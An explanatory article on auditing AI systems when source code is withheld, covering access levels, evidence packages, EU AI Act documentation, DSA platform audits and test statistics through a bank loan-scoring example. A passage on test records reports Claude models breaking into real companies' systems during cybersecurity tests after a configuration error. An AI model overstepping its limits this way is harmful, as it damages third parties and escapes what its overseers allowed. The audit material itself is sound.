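# Auditing AI Systems Without Source Code: Evidence Packages, Version Histories and Data Lineage

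## What an auditor can see when source code is withheld

In an AI audit, someone other than the system's builders systematically checks claims about the system against stated criteria. Regulators use audits to enforce rules, and companies use them to find faults before their customers do. People also use the word more loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes among the word's uses both journalists probing a product from outside and in-house teams reviewing one before launch.

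Auditors often examine AI systems without seeing the source code, the human-written program that trains, runs or surrounds an AI model. The owner may refuse to show it, or the auditee (the organisation under audit) may never have had it. The auditor must then rely on using the system and reading records about it, such as test results, figures on its decisions, change histories and logs.

A bank might screen applicants for personal loans with a model from an outside vendor. For each applicant, the bank sends income, existing debts and payment history to the vendor's server and receives a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of default. The bank's own software approves the loan if the score is below a cut-off, such as 0.30. The bank has records of who applied and what happened afterwards, but the vendor holds nearly all the other information about the system.

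Bank regulators treat withheld source code as ordinary. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US agencies acknowledge that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, but it covers conventional credit-scoring models.

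### Four things people call "the code"

When a vendor declines to hand over "the code", it may mean the program that trained the model, the program that runs the model, the weights or the data. Only the first two are source code, and an auditor would learn something different from each of the four.

The training program produces a model from past loans. It sets what counts as a bad loan (ninety days late, perhaps), which facts about the applicant the model may use, and which kind of error the training penalises most. An auditor who reads it can question those choices. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its objective functions, which define what a model should aim for, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions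 were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the training procedure early on could at least have asked why the weight was five, but could not have worked out how the finished system would rank a given post, because the same procedure produces different models when the data or starting parameters differ.

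The program that runs the model prepares each applicant's data, feeds it in and passes on the result. Even mundane faults in this program can do damage. If it reads a missing income as zero, applicants whom the model would otherwise have scored well will get low scores. Cen and Alur discuss a similar concept, the model "skeleton", which is the type of model and the connections between a system's components, without the weights. When the social network X published its recommendation skeleton, outsiders learned that about half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed. They could see how the system fitted together, but systems with the same skeleton can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

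The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and together with an input they determine the output. An old-fashioned credit scorecard may have a few dozen weights, which a person can read. A large neural network has far too many to read, and a single weight usually means nothing on its own. An auditor who has the weights can still run the model on any input and trace what happens inside. The weights don't record why the developers built the model as they did, which matters because intent is a factor in assigning blame under much of US law, as Cen and Alur point out.

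An auditor could also examine the training data, which in the loan example is a set of old loans. If the set contains very few self-employed borrowers, the auditor might suspect that the model handles them badly, but could not confirm this from the data alone. The same data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this problem model multiplicity or underspecification.

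Cen and Alur conclude that only access to the trained model avoids this problem, because it lets the auditor examine the particular model in service. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an identical model can behave differently under different settings, such as filters, thresholds or data sources. If the bank moves its cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25, it changes who gets a loan without changing the model's weights.

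### Kinds of access

The most widely used terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the loan example, the auditor might invent pairs of applicants who differ in one detail and compare their scores. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the model's intermediate calculations, and can train the model further to see what changes. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer.

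Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built the system and how people use it, including documents, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also put source code in this group. An auditor can therefore have full white-box access without having read any of the training program. If the vendor withholds the source code, the auditor may still have a great deal of other outside-the-box access.

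| Item in the loan example | Kind of access | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores returned for chosen applications | Black-box | Bank and vendor |
| Weights and intermediate calculations | White-box | Vendor |
| Training program and scoring program | Outside-the-box | Vendor |
| Old loans used for training | Outside-the-box | Vendor |
| Vendor's internal test results | Outside-the-box | Vendor, and the bank if its contract says so |
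| Cut-offs, loan decisions, complaints | Outside-the-box | Bank |

Other authors define these access levels differently. Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include the training data as well. They define grey-box access as holding the logs and settings of a deployed system without the weights or training data, and they consider it the most common position for an investigator. The bank would be a grey-box investigator under their definition, but under those of Casper and colleagues it has black-box access to the model and some outside-the-box access to everything around it. An audit report that states only "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous, and a list of what the auditor actually held is more informative.

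Some schemes also tie access to the model to access to information about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. This may suit negotiations with a large AI developer, but it fits the loan example badly because the bank's auditor may only be able to query the model but have years of decisions and repayments to read.

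Different parties also often hold different parts of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, supplied by another company, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match logs against events and replay the parts it controls, but only the supplier can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and must infer the cause, with less confidence than either company. The evidence is split in much the same way between the bank, which knows which applicants later repaid, and its vendor, which knows how the score was produced.

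### Why owners withhold the code

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar reason for withholding source code. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and the law often protects it. For example, the risk-assessment section of California's Consumer Privacy Act does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs as competition has grown.

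Owners also worry about security, because someone who obtains a model's internals can copy it or search for inputs that defeat it. A fraud ring with the vendor's scoring program, for example, could work out which false applications would pass. Privacy is a separate concern and applies mainly to the data. The old loan records describe real borrowers, and in the European Union even regulators must respect principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data.

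Finally, the bank cannot show an auditor material that the vendor never gave it. This is probably the hardest obstacle, because it remains even when the bank is willing to help. The auditor has to approach the vendor, who may have no contract with the auditor and no duty to reply.

These reasons do not justify withholding everything. Protecting borrowers' privacy does not require hiding the training program, nor does protecting a trade secret in that program require hiding last year's test results. Outside auditors can also examine material that stays confidential. Casper and colleagues note that financial auditors do this under non-disclosure terms, and suggest that AI auditors could work on the owner's premises or through an interface that lets them run analyses without copying the weights.

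### Claims, criteria, evidence and assurance

An auditable claim names the system, the behaviour and the conditions. "The loan model is fair" is too vague to audit. An auditable version would be that between January and June, version 3 of the model, at the bank's cut-off of 0.30, led the bank to approve women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) ask for the same three details in claims about robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change.

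The 80% figure is the criterion, which is the benchmark the auditor measures the facts against. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice can decide the result, because the same loans might pass a test of equal approval rates and fail one of equal error rates.

Auditors of AI can borrow accountancy's concept of evidence. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical accounts, defines evidence as the information a practitioner uses to reach a conclusion. It separates the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) from its appropriateness (its quality). Suppose an auditor is testing a claim about version 3 of the bank's model. Fifty thousand decisions from version 2 would not be appropriate evidence, despite their number, and thirty decisions from version 3 would be appropriate but far too few.

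Assurance is the degree of confidence that the finished audit supports, and the IAASB distinguishes two degrees. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion, for example that the approval figures are correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. A hurried reader can mistake a report that nothing came to light for an opinion that the figures are correct, which may take several more months of work to reach.

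Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months with query access and limited internal information, taking the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months or longer, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. The third requires white-box access over several years, and the fourth aims to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. The scheme excludes companies that only deploy someone else's model, so it does not cover the bank. Its logic still applies there, because each level depends on how much the auditor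 has to take on trust, and an auditor without source code has to take more on trust unless other evidence makes up for the missing code.

### Developers, internal auditors and outsiders

The vendor's data scientists test their model when they run it on loans they kept out of the training data. The result is evidence for an audit, but it is not itself an audit. A test shows how the model behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor must judge whether all the evidence together is adequate for the claim, as Owotogbe and colleagues put it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

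Internal auditors work for the organization being audited but are separate from the team that built or runs the system. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies distinguish a bank's internal auditors from its model developers and validators. Developers test a model while they build it, and validators then assess its reliability and limits, normally before its first use. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's overall practice of managing models is rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the developers' or validators' work.

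Cen and Alur call outside auditors "external" if the auditee hires them and "third-party" if it does not, as with regulators, journalists and non-profits. Brundage and colleagues call both kinds third-party, so it is useful to find out who pays the auditor.

Internal auditors usually see more of a system than external auditors do, but people usually trust external auditors more. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), internal auditors have direct access to systems, while external auditors may see only the outputs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly find that internal teams get white-box access, trusted third parties get grey-box access, regulators get grey- or white-box access, and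 academics, campaigners and users get black-box access.

The loan example does not fit this pattern, because the bank's internal auditors are outsiders to the vendor. They can open every loan file and interview every loan officer, but they may know no more about the model than a journalist with a login.

### Bias, drift and systemic failure

Auditors of a system like the bank's look mainly for three kinds of problem. One is bias, a systematic tendency to produce different or worse outcomes for particular groups. Suppose the vendor trained its model on data from very few recent immigrants, and the model treats their short credit histories as a sign of high risk. It then gives them worse scores than their later repayments justify, month after month.

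Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its performance, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if interest rates rise, many borrowers may default on a level of debt they used to carry comfortably, while the model still scores that debt as safe. Drift in this sense happens without anyone altering the system, unlike what Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift", where someone changes the settings after the audit.

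A systemic failure is a fault that recurs across many cases because of a shared cause in the system or the organisation. For example, suppose a credit bureau changes the format of one field, and the vendor's program starts to read blank entries as missed payments. The program would then wrongly rate thousands of applicants as bad risks, at this bank and at every other customer of the vendor. The Federal Reserve and its partners advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate because shared data or assumptions can cause problems in several models at once.

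From the bank's side of the contract, the kinds of trouble can be hard to tell apart. If the bureau's blank entries are most common among young applicants, the fault will look like age bias in the approval figures and like drift in a monthly chart of scores. Each rejection letter, read on its own, will look like an ordinary decision about a person with a poor payment record.

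## Evidence packages: what they contain and who can demand them

An evidence package is a set of records that ties each claim about a system to the material meant to support it. A vendor that sends an auditor 4,000 pages of test output has not supplied one if the auditor cannot tell which pages are supposed to show that the model treats women fairly.

Suppose the bank in the loan example puts together a small package for January to June. The bank says it used version 3 of the vendor's model throughout, with a cut-off of 0.30.

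| Claim | Evidence in the package | Who holds it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 scored every application | Version number beside each score in the bank's log; vendor's release notes | Bank and vendor | Search the log for other version numbers |
| The bank approved women at a rate at least 80% of that for men | Counts of applications and approvals by sex | Bank | Recount from the loan files |
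| An application with no income figure goes to a loan officer without a score | Record of a test with 200 such applications | Bank | Repeat the test |
| The score is as accurate for self-employed applicants as for employees | None, apart from a sentence in the vendor's brochure | Nobody, as far as the bank knows | Report the claim as unsupported |

The version claim is a good one for the auditor to check first, because the others depend on it. If version 4 scored the applications in May and June, the approval counts combine results from two models, and the blank-income test may apply to a model the bank no longer uses.

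The claim about self-employed applicants may well be true, but the brochure only repeats it, and the bank has too few self-employed borrowers with a long enough repayment record to check it. The bank could ask the vendor for test results split by type of employment, wait for more repayments, or withdraw the claim. It should not simply delete the row, because a reader would then see support for every claim in the package and could not tell that one had been removed.

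### Model cards, technical files and safety cases

Developers already produce several kinds of document that resemble evidence packages. The most common is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, often with results for different groups. The vendor's card might give an accuracy of 91% for employees and 84% for the self-employed, and the bank's auditor would then know that the brochure was wrong or out of date. But for an auditor a model card is mainly a source of claims, because it normally comes without the test data or records needed to check its figures.

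A technical file is the set of documents that a law or standard requires for a product. Its structure follows those requirements, so a file can have something under every heading and still leave a particular claim unsupported.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and some AI developers now do something similar. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot help a novice make a weapon. To support this, the developer could cite tests the model failed and give reasons for thinking that a capable model would have passed them. An evidence package could supply the test results, but a safety case also needs the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. That reasoning can be wrong even if every record is genuine,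 for example because the tests were too hard to reveal partial ability.

### The technical file under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a technical file for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the loan model would qualify. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" because it developed the model and put it on the market, and the bank is the "deployer" because it uses the model.

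The European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists what the provider must put in the file. It begins with a general description: the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, the hardware it needs and the instructions for its users. A much longer part covers development. The provider must set out:

- the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including what the system optimises for
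- any models or tools taken from third parties, and how the provider changed them
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the tests, the data and metrics used in them, and any potentially discriminatory impacts, with test logs and signed, dated test reports
- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

The file must also cover human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management and foreseeable unintended outcomes. It must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

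The file therefore describes in prose much of what an auditor would look for in the source code. For instance, the entry on what the system optimises for could have revealed Facebook's emoji weighting if it had been honest and detailed enough. That condition matters because most of Annex IV consists of the provider's descriptions of its own product. The main exceptions are the test logs and signed reports, which date from the time of the test and carry somebody's name, so an auditor can compare the descriptions with them.

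For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Under the amending law published on EUR-Lex, smaller companies may use a simplified form, but they must still cover the same elements.

None of these documentation duties binds the vendor yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among these systems. Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's European association, notes that the date for high-risk AI embedded in other products is now 2 August 2028. The recitals to the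 European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, before the rules apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

### Logs and how long they last

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The technical file must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market.

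Six months is a short time to keep logs for a loan. A borrower who takes out a loan in January and stops paying in October will be ninety days late the following January, a year after the model produced the score. If the vendor deleted its logs in July, nobody can check which inputs its program received. Banks must keep their own logs as part of the records that financial-services law requires, possibly for longer than six months, but that does not oblige an outside vendor to do the same. An auditor who expects to examine defaults should ask about retention before the audit period begins, when there is still time to change it.

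### Who can demand the file, and when they can reach the code

The public authority that polices high-risk AI has the strongest claim to the provider's records. For systems that banks use to provide financial services, this is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 74*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider to give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where the authority needs them for its work. The authority may also access the data remotely, for example through an interface for querying it on the provider's servers.

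Source code is subject to stricter rules. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose a vendor states in its file that the model ignores postcodes. The supervisor submits pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and gets different scores. It then requests the design documents and training data but finds no explanation in either. Another part of the program may be converting the postcode into another variable, such as a regional price index, and passing that to the model. The supervisor now has a good case for reading the code, which it would not have had at the start.

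The order helps auditors by giving a provider that wants to keep its code private a reason to document the system well, since thin documents are more likely to prove insufficient. Having no documents doesn't help the provider either, because the amended Act treats missing technical documentation as a breach in itself, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the breach persists, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market.

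Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the requirements that would justify a request for source code do not apply to the loan model until December 2027, so a supervisor could hardly meet the first condition before then.

Other parties can demand much less:

- **The bank** gets instructions for use and whatever its contract provides. Its position improves if it becomes the provider itself, for example by selling the system under its own name or substantially modifying it. The original vendor must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.
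- **A rejected applicant** can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, but has no right to the file.
- **A journalist or academic** has no general right to the file under these provisions.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, it is the European Commission that can demand the provider's documentation and fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the information is insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can request access to it, including its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks across the EU, without first having to show that the documents were insufficient.

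### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government's power to demand code may also depend on where the vendor is based, because several trade agreements bar governments from making foreign companies disclose source code. Negotiators introduced these clauses largely because exporters feared that a state would demand their code as a condition of market access and pass it to local competitors.

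Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, bars the three governments from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". Regulators and courts may still require a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

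If the bank were Canadian and the vendor American, Canada could not require every foreign vendor of credit models to file its code before selling them. A Canadian regulator could still ask for the code during a particular examination. This exception may be fairly wide for banks, because bank supervisors also call their routine reviews "examinations". It is less helpful to private auditors, because it covers only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities. It does not appear to cover a law that required vendors to open their code to a private audit firm as a condition of sale.

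Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement is a broader ban with different exceptions. It forbids either side from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of the other side, whether or not market access depends on it. The ban does not affect courts, competition authorities enforcing competition law, or regulators acting under laws on the safety of users online. Companies can still share code under a contract. The agreement's general exceptions, and its special exception for financial regulation, can cover measures that are part of a certification procedure.

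It is less clear how this fits with Article 74 of the AI Act. An EU financial supervisor that wanted the source code of a British vendor's scoring program would probably rely on the exception for financial regulation, because it could not easily call credit scoring a matter of online safety. The vendor might contest the use of that exception. Most of the evidence package would not raise this problem, because test results, logs and decision records are not source code. A model's weights are not source code either, on an ordinary reading, although a vendor might argue that they are part of a protected algorithm.

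Not all governments still want such clauses. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar proposal in World Trade Organization talks, to leave room for its own debate about regulating technology companies. The USMCA clause stayed in place.

### A fuller package for frontier developers

Annex IV describes what a provider must document. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) goes further, pairing each piece of evidence with a way for an auditor to test it. The proposal is for internal auditors at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and follows a system from the company's early decisions to its use by customers.

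| Phase | Examples of evidence | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, unredacted board minutes, stated limits on risk | Look for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern |
| Data governance | Records of data sources, privacy assessments, filtering logs | Trace a worrying output back to the training data |
| Model development | Saved weights, change logs for training code, bias test reports | Confirm that the weights in service match those that passed the safety tests |
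| Before release | Full reports of attacks on the model by testers, dangerous-capability tests | Check that fixes address root causes as well as the particular prompts |
| After release | Access and security logs, incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, its controls or company policy |

The tests are the most valuable part. A safety framework is easy to write, so its existence proves little. Gomez and colleagues recommend that the auditor look for documented occasions when the framework stopped or changed a release. If there are none in three years, the auditor can ask whether nothing risky came up or the framework has no force.

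Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types by what it can establish. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows how the company intends to behave. Procedural information, such as system documentation and evaluation methods, shows whether it has designed suitable controls. Operational information, which comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, shows whether people follow those procedures. Technical information, which includes weights, logs and code, gives direct evidence of what the system does. If the company refuses technical access even under tight security, they say the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions.

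The 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax shows why policies are not enough. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied.

Some outside reviewers have worked with less than full access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to dangerous levels of capability. It worked from documentation and made recommendations about the method, but did not test the model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, and identified where the evidence was strong or limited. In both cases METR could judge whether the company's approach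 made sense, but had to rely more on the company's word that it had carried out the approach as described.

The table in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* is an audit design with no record of results. It also assumes insider access. For instance, searching change logs for a hidden backdoor requires reading the training code. The bank's internal auditors are outsiders to the vendor, so they could apply little beyond the governance tests and most of the post-release tests.

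Evidence packages can also go out of date. Major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, while companies typically audit even their high-risk areas once a year. A package that was accurate in January may describe a retired model by June. The underlying evidence can also be deleted. In their sample audit finding, the company had purged key data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated.

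### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires audits based on company records. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit that the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each legal obligation. The obligations range from answering complaints to explaining how recommendation systems work, so much of the audit concerns algorithms.

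Platforms must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and must answer their questions. The published reports do not always show how the auditors used this access. The audit report on X (2025) has an appendix that lists the auditor's tests, with their nature, timing and results. Other reports give less detail. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares 23 reports from the second yearly round, found that some did not consistently specify how the auditor had tested each obligation.

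The auditors used two broad methods. Control-based testing means checking whether the platform's internal procedures work, such as whether someone reviews late complaints every week. Substantive testing means examining the results directly, such as by timing the replies to a sample of complaints. Control-based testing is quicker, but it works only if the platform has good procedures and keeps good records of them. KPMG found that no platform's controls over its recommendation systems were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone. At the fashion retailer Zalando, auditors did not consider the controls sufficient for any opinion.

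Substantive audit work did find faults that readers of the platforms' public reports would have missed, because they had nothing to compare the published figures with. Auditors found mismatches between internal data and the published figures on content moderation. They also found that some platforms monitored only part of the process that sends moderation decisions to a public EU database, so some decisions arrived twice and others never arrived.

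Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, even though 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative. This happened because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a service that failed one obligation from one that failed twenty.

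Those percentages also leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. These two and Zalando had the highest shares of individual obligations without a conclusion, at 17% to 20%. Across all the services, auditors reached no conclusion in about 18% of cases on whether a platform had properly assessed its systemic risks, meaning dangers to society such as the spread of illegal content. They reached no conclusion on the duty to protect minors in 14% of cases.

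Zalando's auditor gave insufficient evidence as the reason for not reaching a conclusion. For Facebook and Instagram, the stated reason was mainly that the European Commission had open investigations. An open investigation doesn't put any records out of the auditor's reach, so these refusals are weak evidence about whether the records were good enough. But because of them, the audits often reached no conclusion on the questions that most worried the Commission.

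Auditors also handled the same situation differently. X, like Facebook and Instagram, faced several investigations, but its auditor responded with a negative overall opinion, even though KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual obligations. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share in the second, at 23%. Some of that increase may come from the counting method, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation under that article, so a single negative opinion can count several times.

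Critics doubt that the audits change much. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes how X, after a critical first audit, hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working towards the first auditor's recommendations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data, a subject that the audits cover. A reader who had relied on BDO's opinions about individual obligations would not have expected the fine, although the fine and the audit may concern different periods. The civil-liberties group Liberties compared two years of the platforms' own risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

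KPMG, whose business includes auditing, is more positive. It notes that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% in a year, and that negative opinions on recommendation systems disappeared. But it also reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how those systems weight different factors. A platform can evidently satisfy an auditor on this part of the law without telling outsiders which factors count most in its recommendations.

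The third round of Digital Services Act reports began to appear in late November 2026 and was still incomplete on 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports do not establish whether platforms keep people safe. They also describe a disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. FTI can report that finding, but enforcement is the Commission's job.

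These audits will soon extend to a chatbot. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and it has yet to have its first audit under the DSA.

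## Test records and what a passed test shows

The bank's evidence package in the loan example contains one test. The bank sent the live system 200 applications with no income figure, and every one went to a loan officer without a score. An auditor who is told only that "all 200 passed" has to trust the bank.

A test record is an account of a test complete enough for someone else to check or repeat it. The bank's might look like this:

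| Item | In the bank's test | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | Blank-income applications get no score; a single score counts as a failure | Nobody can move the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Version and settings | Version 3, cut-off 0.30 | The result may not hold for version 4 |
| Test data and how the bank drew it | 200 website applications from March, picked at random, with the income figure deleted | Shows which applicants the result covers |
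| Scoring rule | A script searches the log for a score beside each application number | A mistake in the script could hide failures |
| Raw outputs | The log entries for all 200 | The auditor can recount them |
| Failed and discarded runs | Eleven applications that timed out, which the bank resubmitted | The timeouts may be failures |

If the blank field made the vendor's program crash, the eleven timeouts are the most interesting results in the test, though the bank might attribute them to a slow network.

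A result holds only under the conditions of the test, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress. An image classifier that stays accurate on noisy pictures may still fail in fog. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED also asks evaluators to state the context of use their results are meant to inform.

Tests of large language models need longer records. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. It calls for a sample question, the safety measures active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It also covers elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings. Without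 that information, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the testers.

Some of these details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent body instead and include its statement in the report. A vendor with confidential test data could do the same. The checklist covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have run a poor test.

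Raw outputs can matter more than the score. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident only while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A table of scores and intended settings would not have shown an auditor the incidents or the configuration mistake.

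### Reading a record and repeating a test

Re-performance means that the auditor repeats a test or calculation instead of reading the auditee's account of it. The bank's auditor could recount the 200 log entries, which would expose a scoring mistake. Resubmitting the same 200 applications would also expose invented results, and drawing 200 new ones would expose a sample the bank had picked because it would pass.

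Outside evaluators of frontier models often repeat a few tests themselves but mostly read the developer's records. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. METR acknowledges in its summary that it had to take most of the 212 scores on trust, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

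Repeating a test requires enough time and continued access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, and that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Query limits can also leave them with too few results to be statistically meaningful. Later auditors cannot repeat a test if the developer has replaced and withdrawn the model.

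A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor who repeats a test should expect a similar failure rate, not identical answers.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

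(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
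| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bank's 200 clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. If 4,000 applicants a year leave out their income, about 60 of them could still receive a score. A bank would need about 30,000 clean trials to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000.

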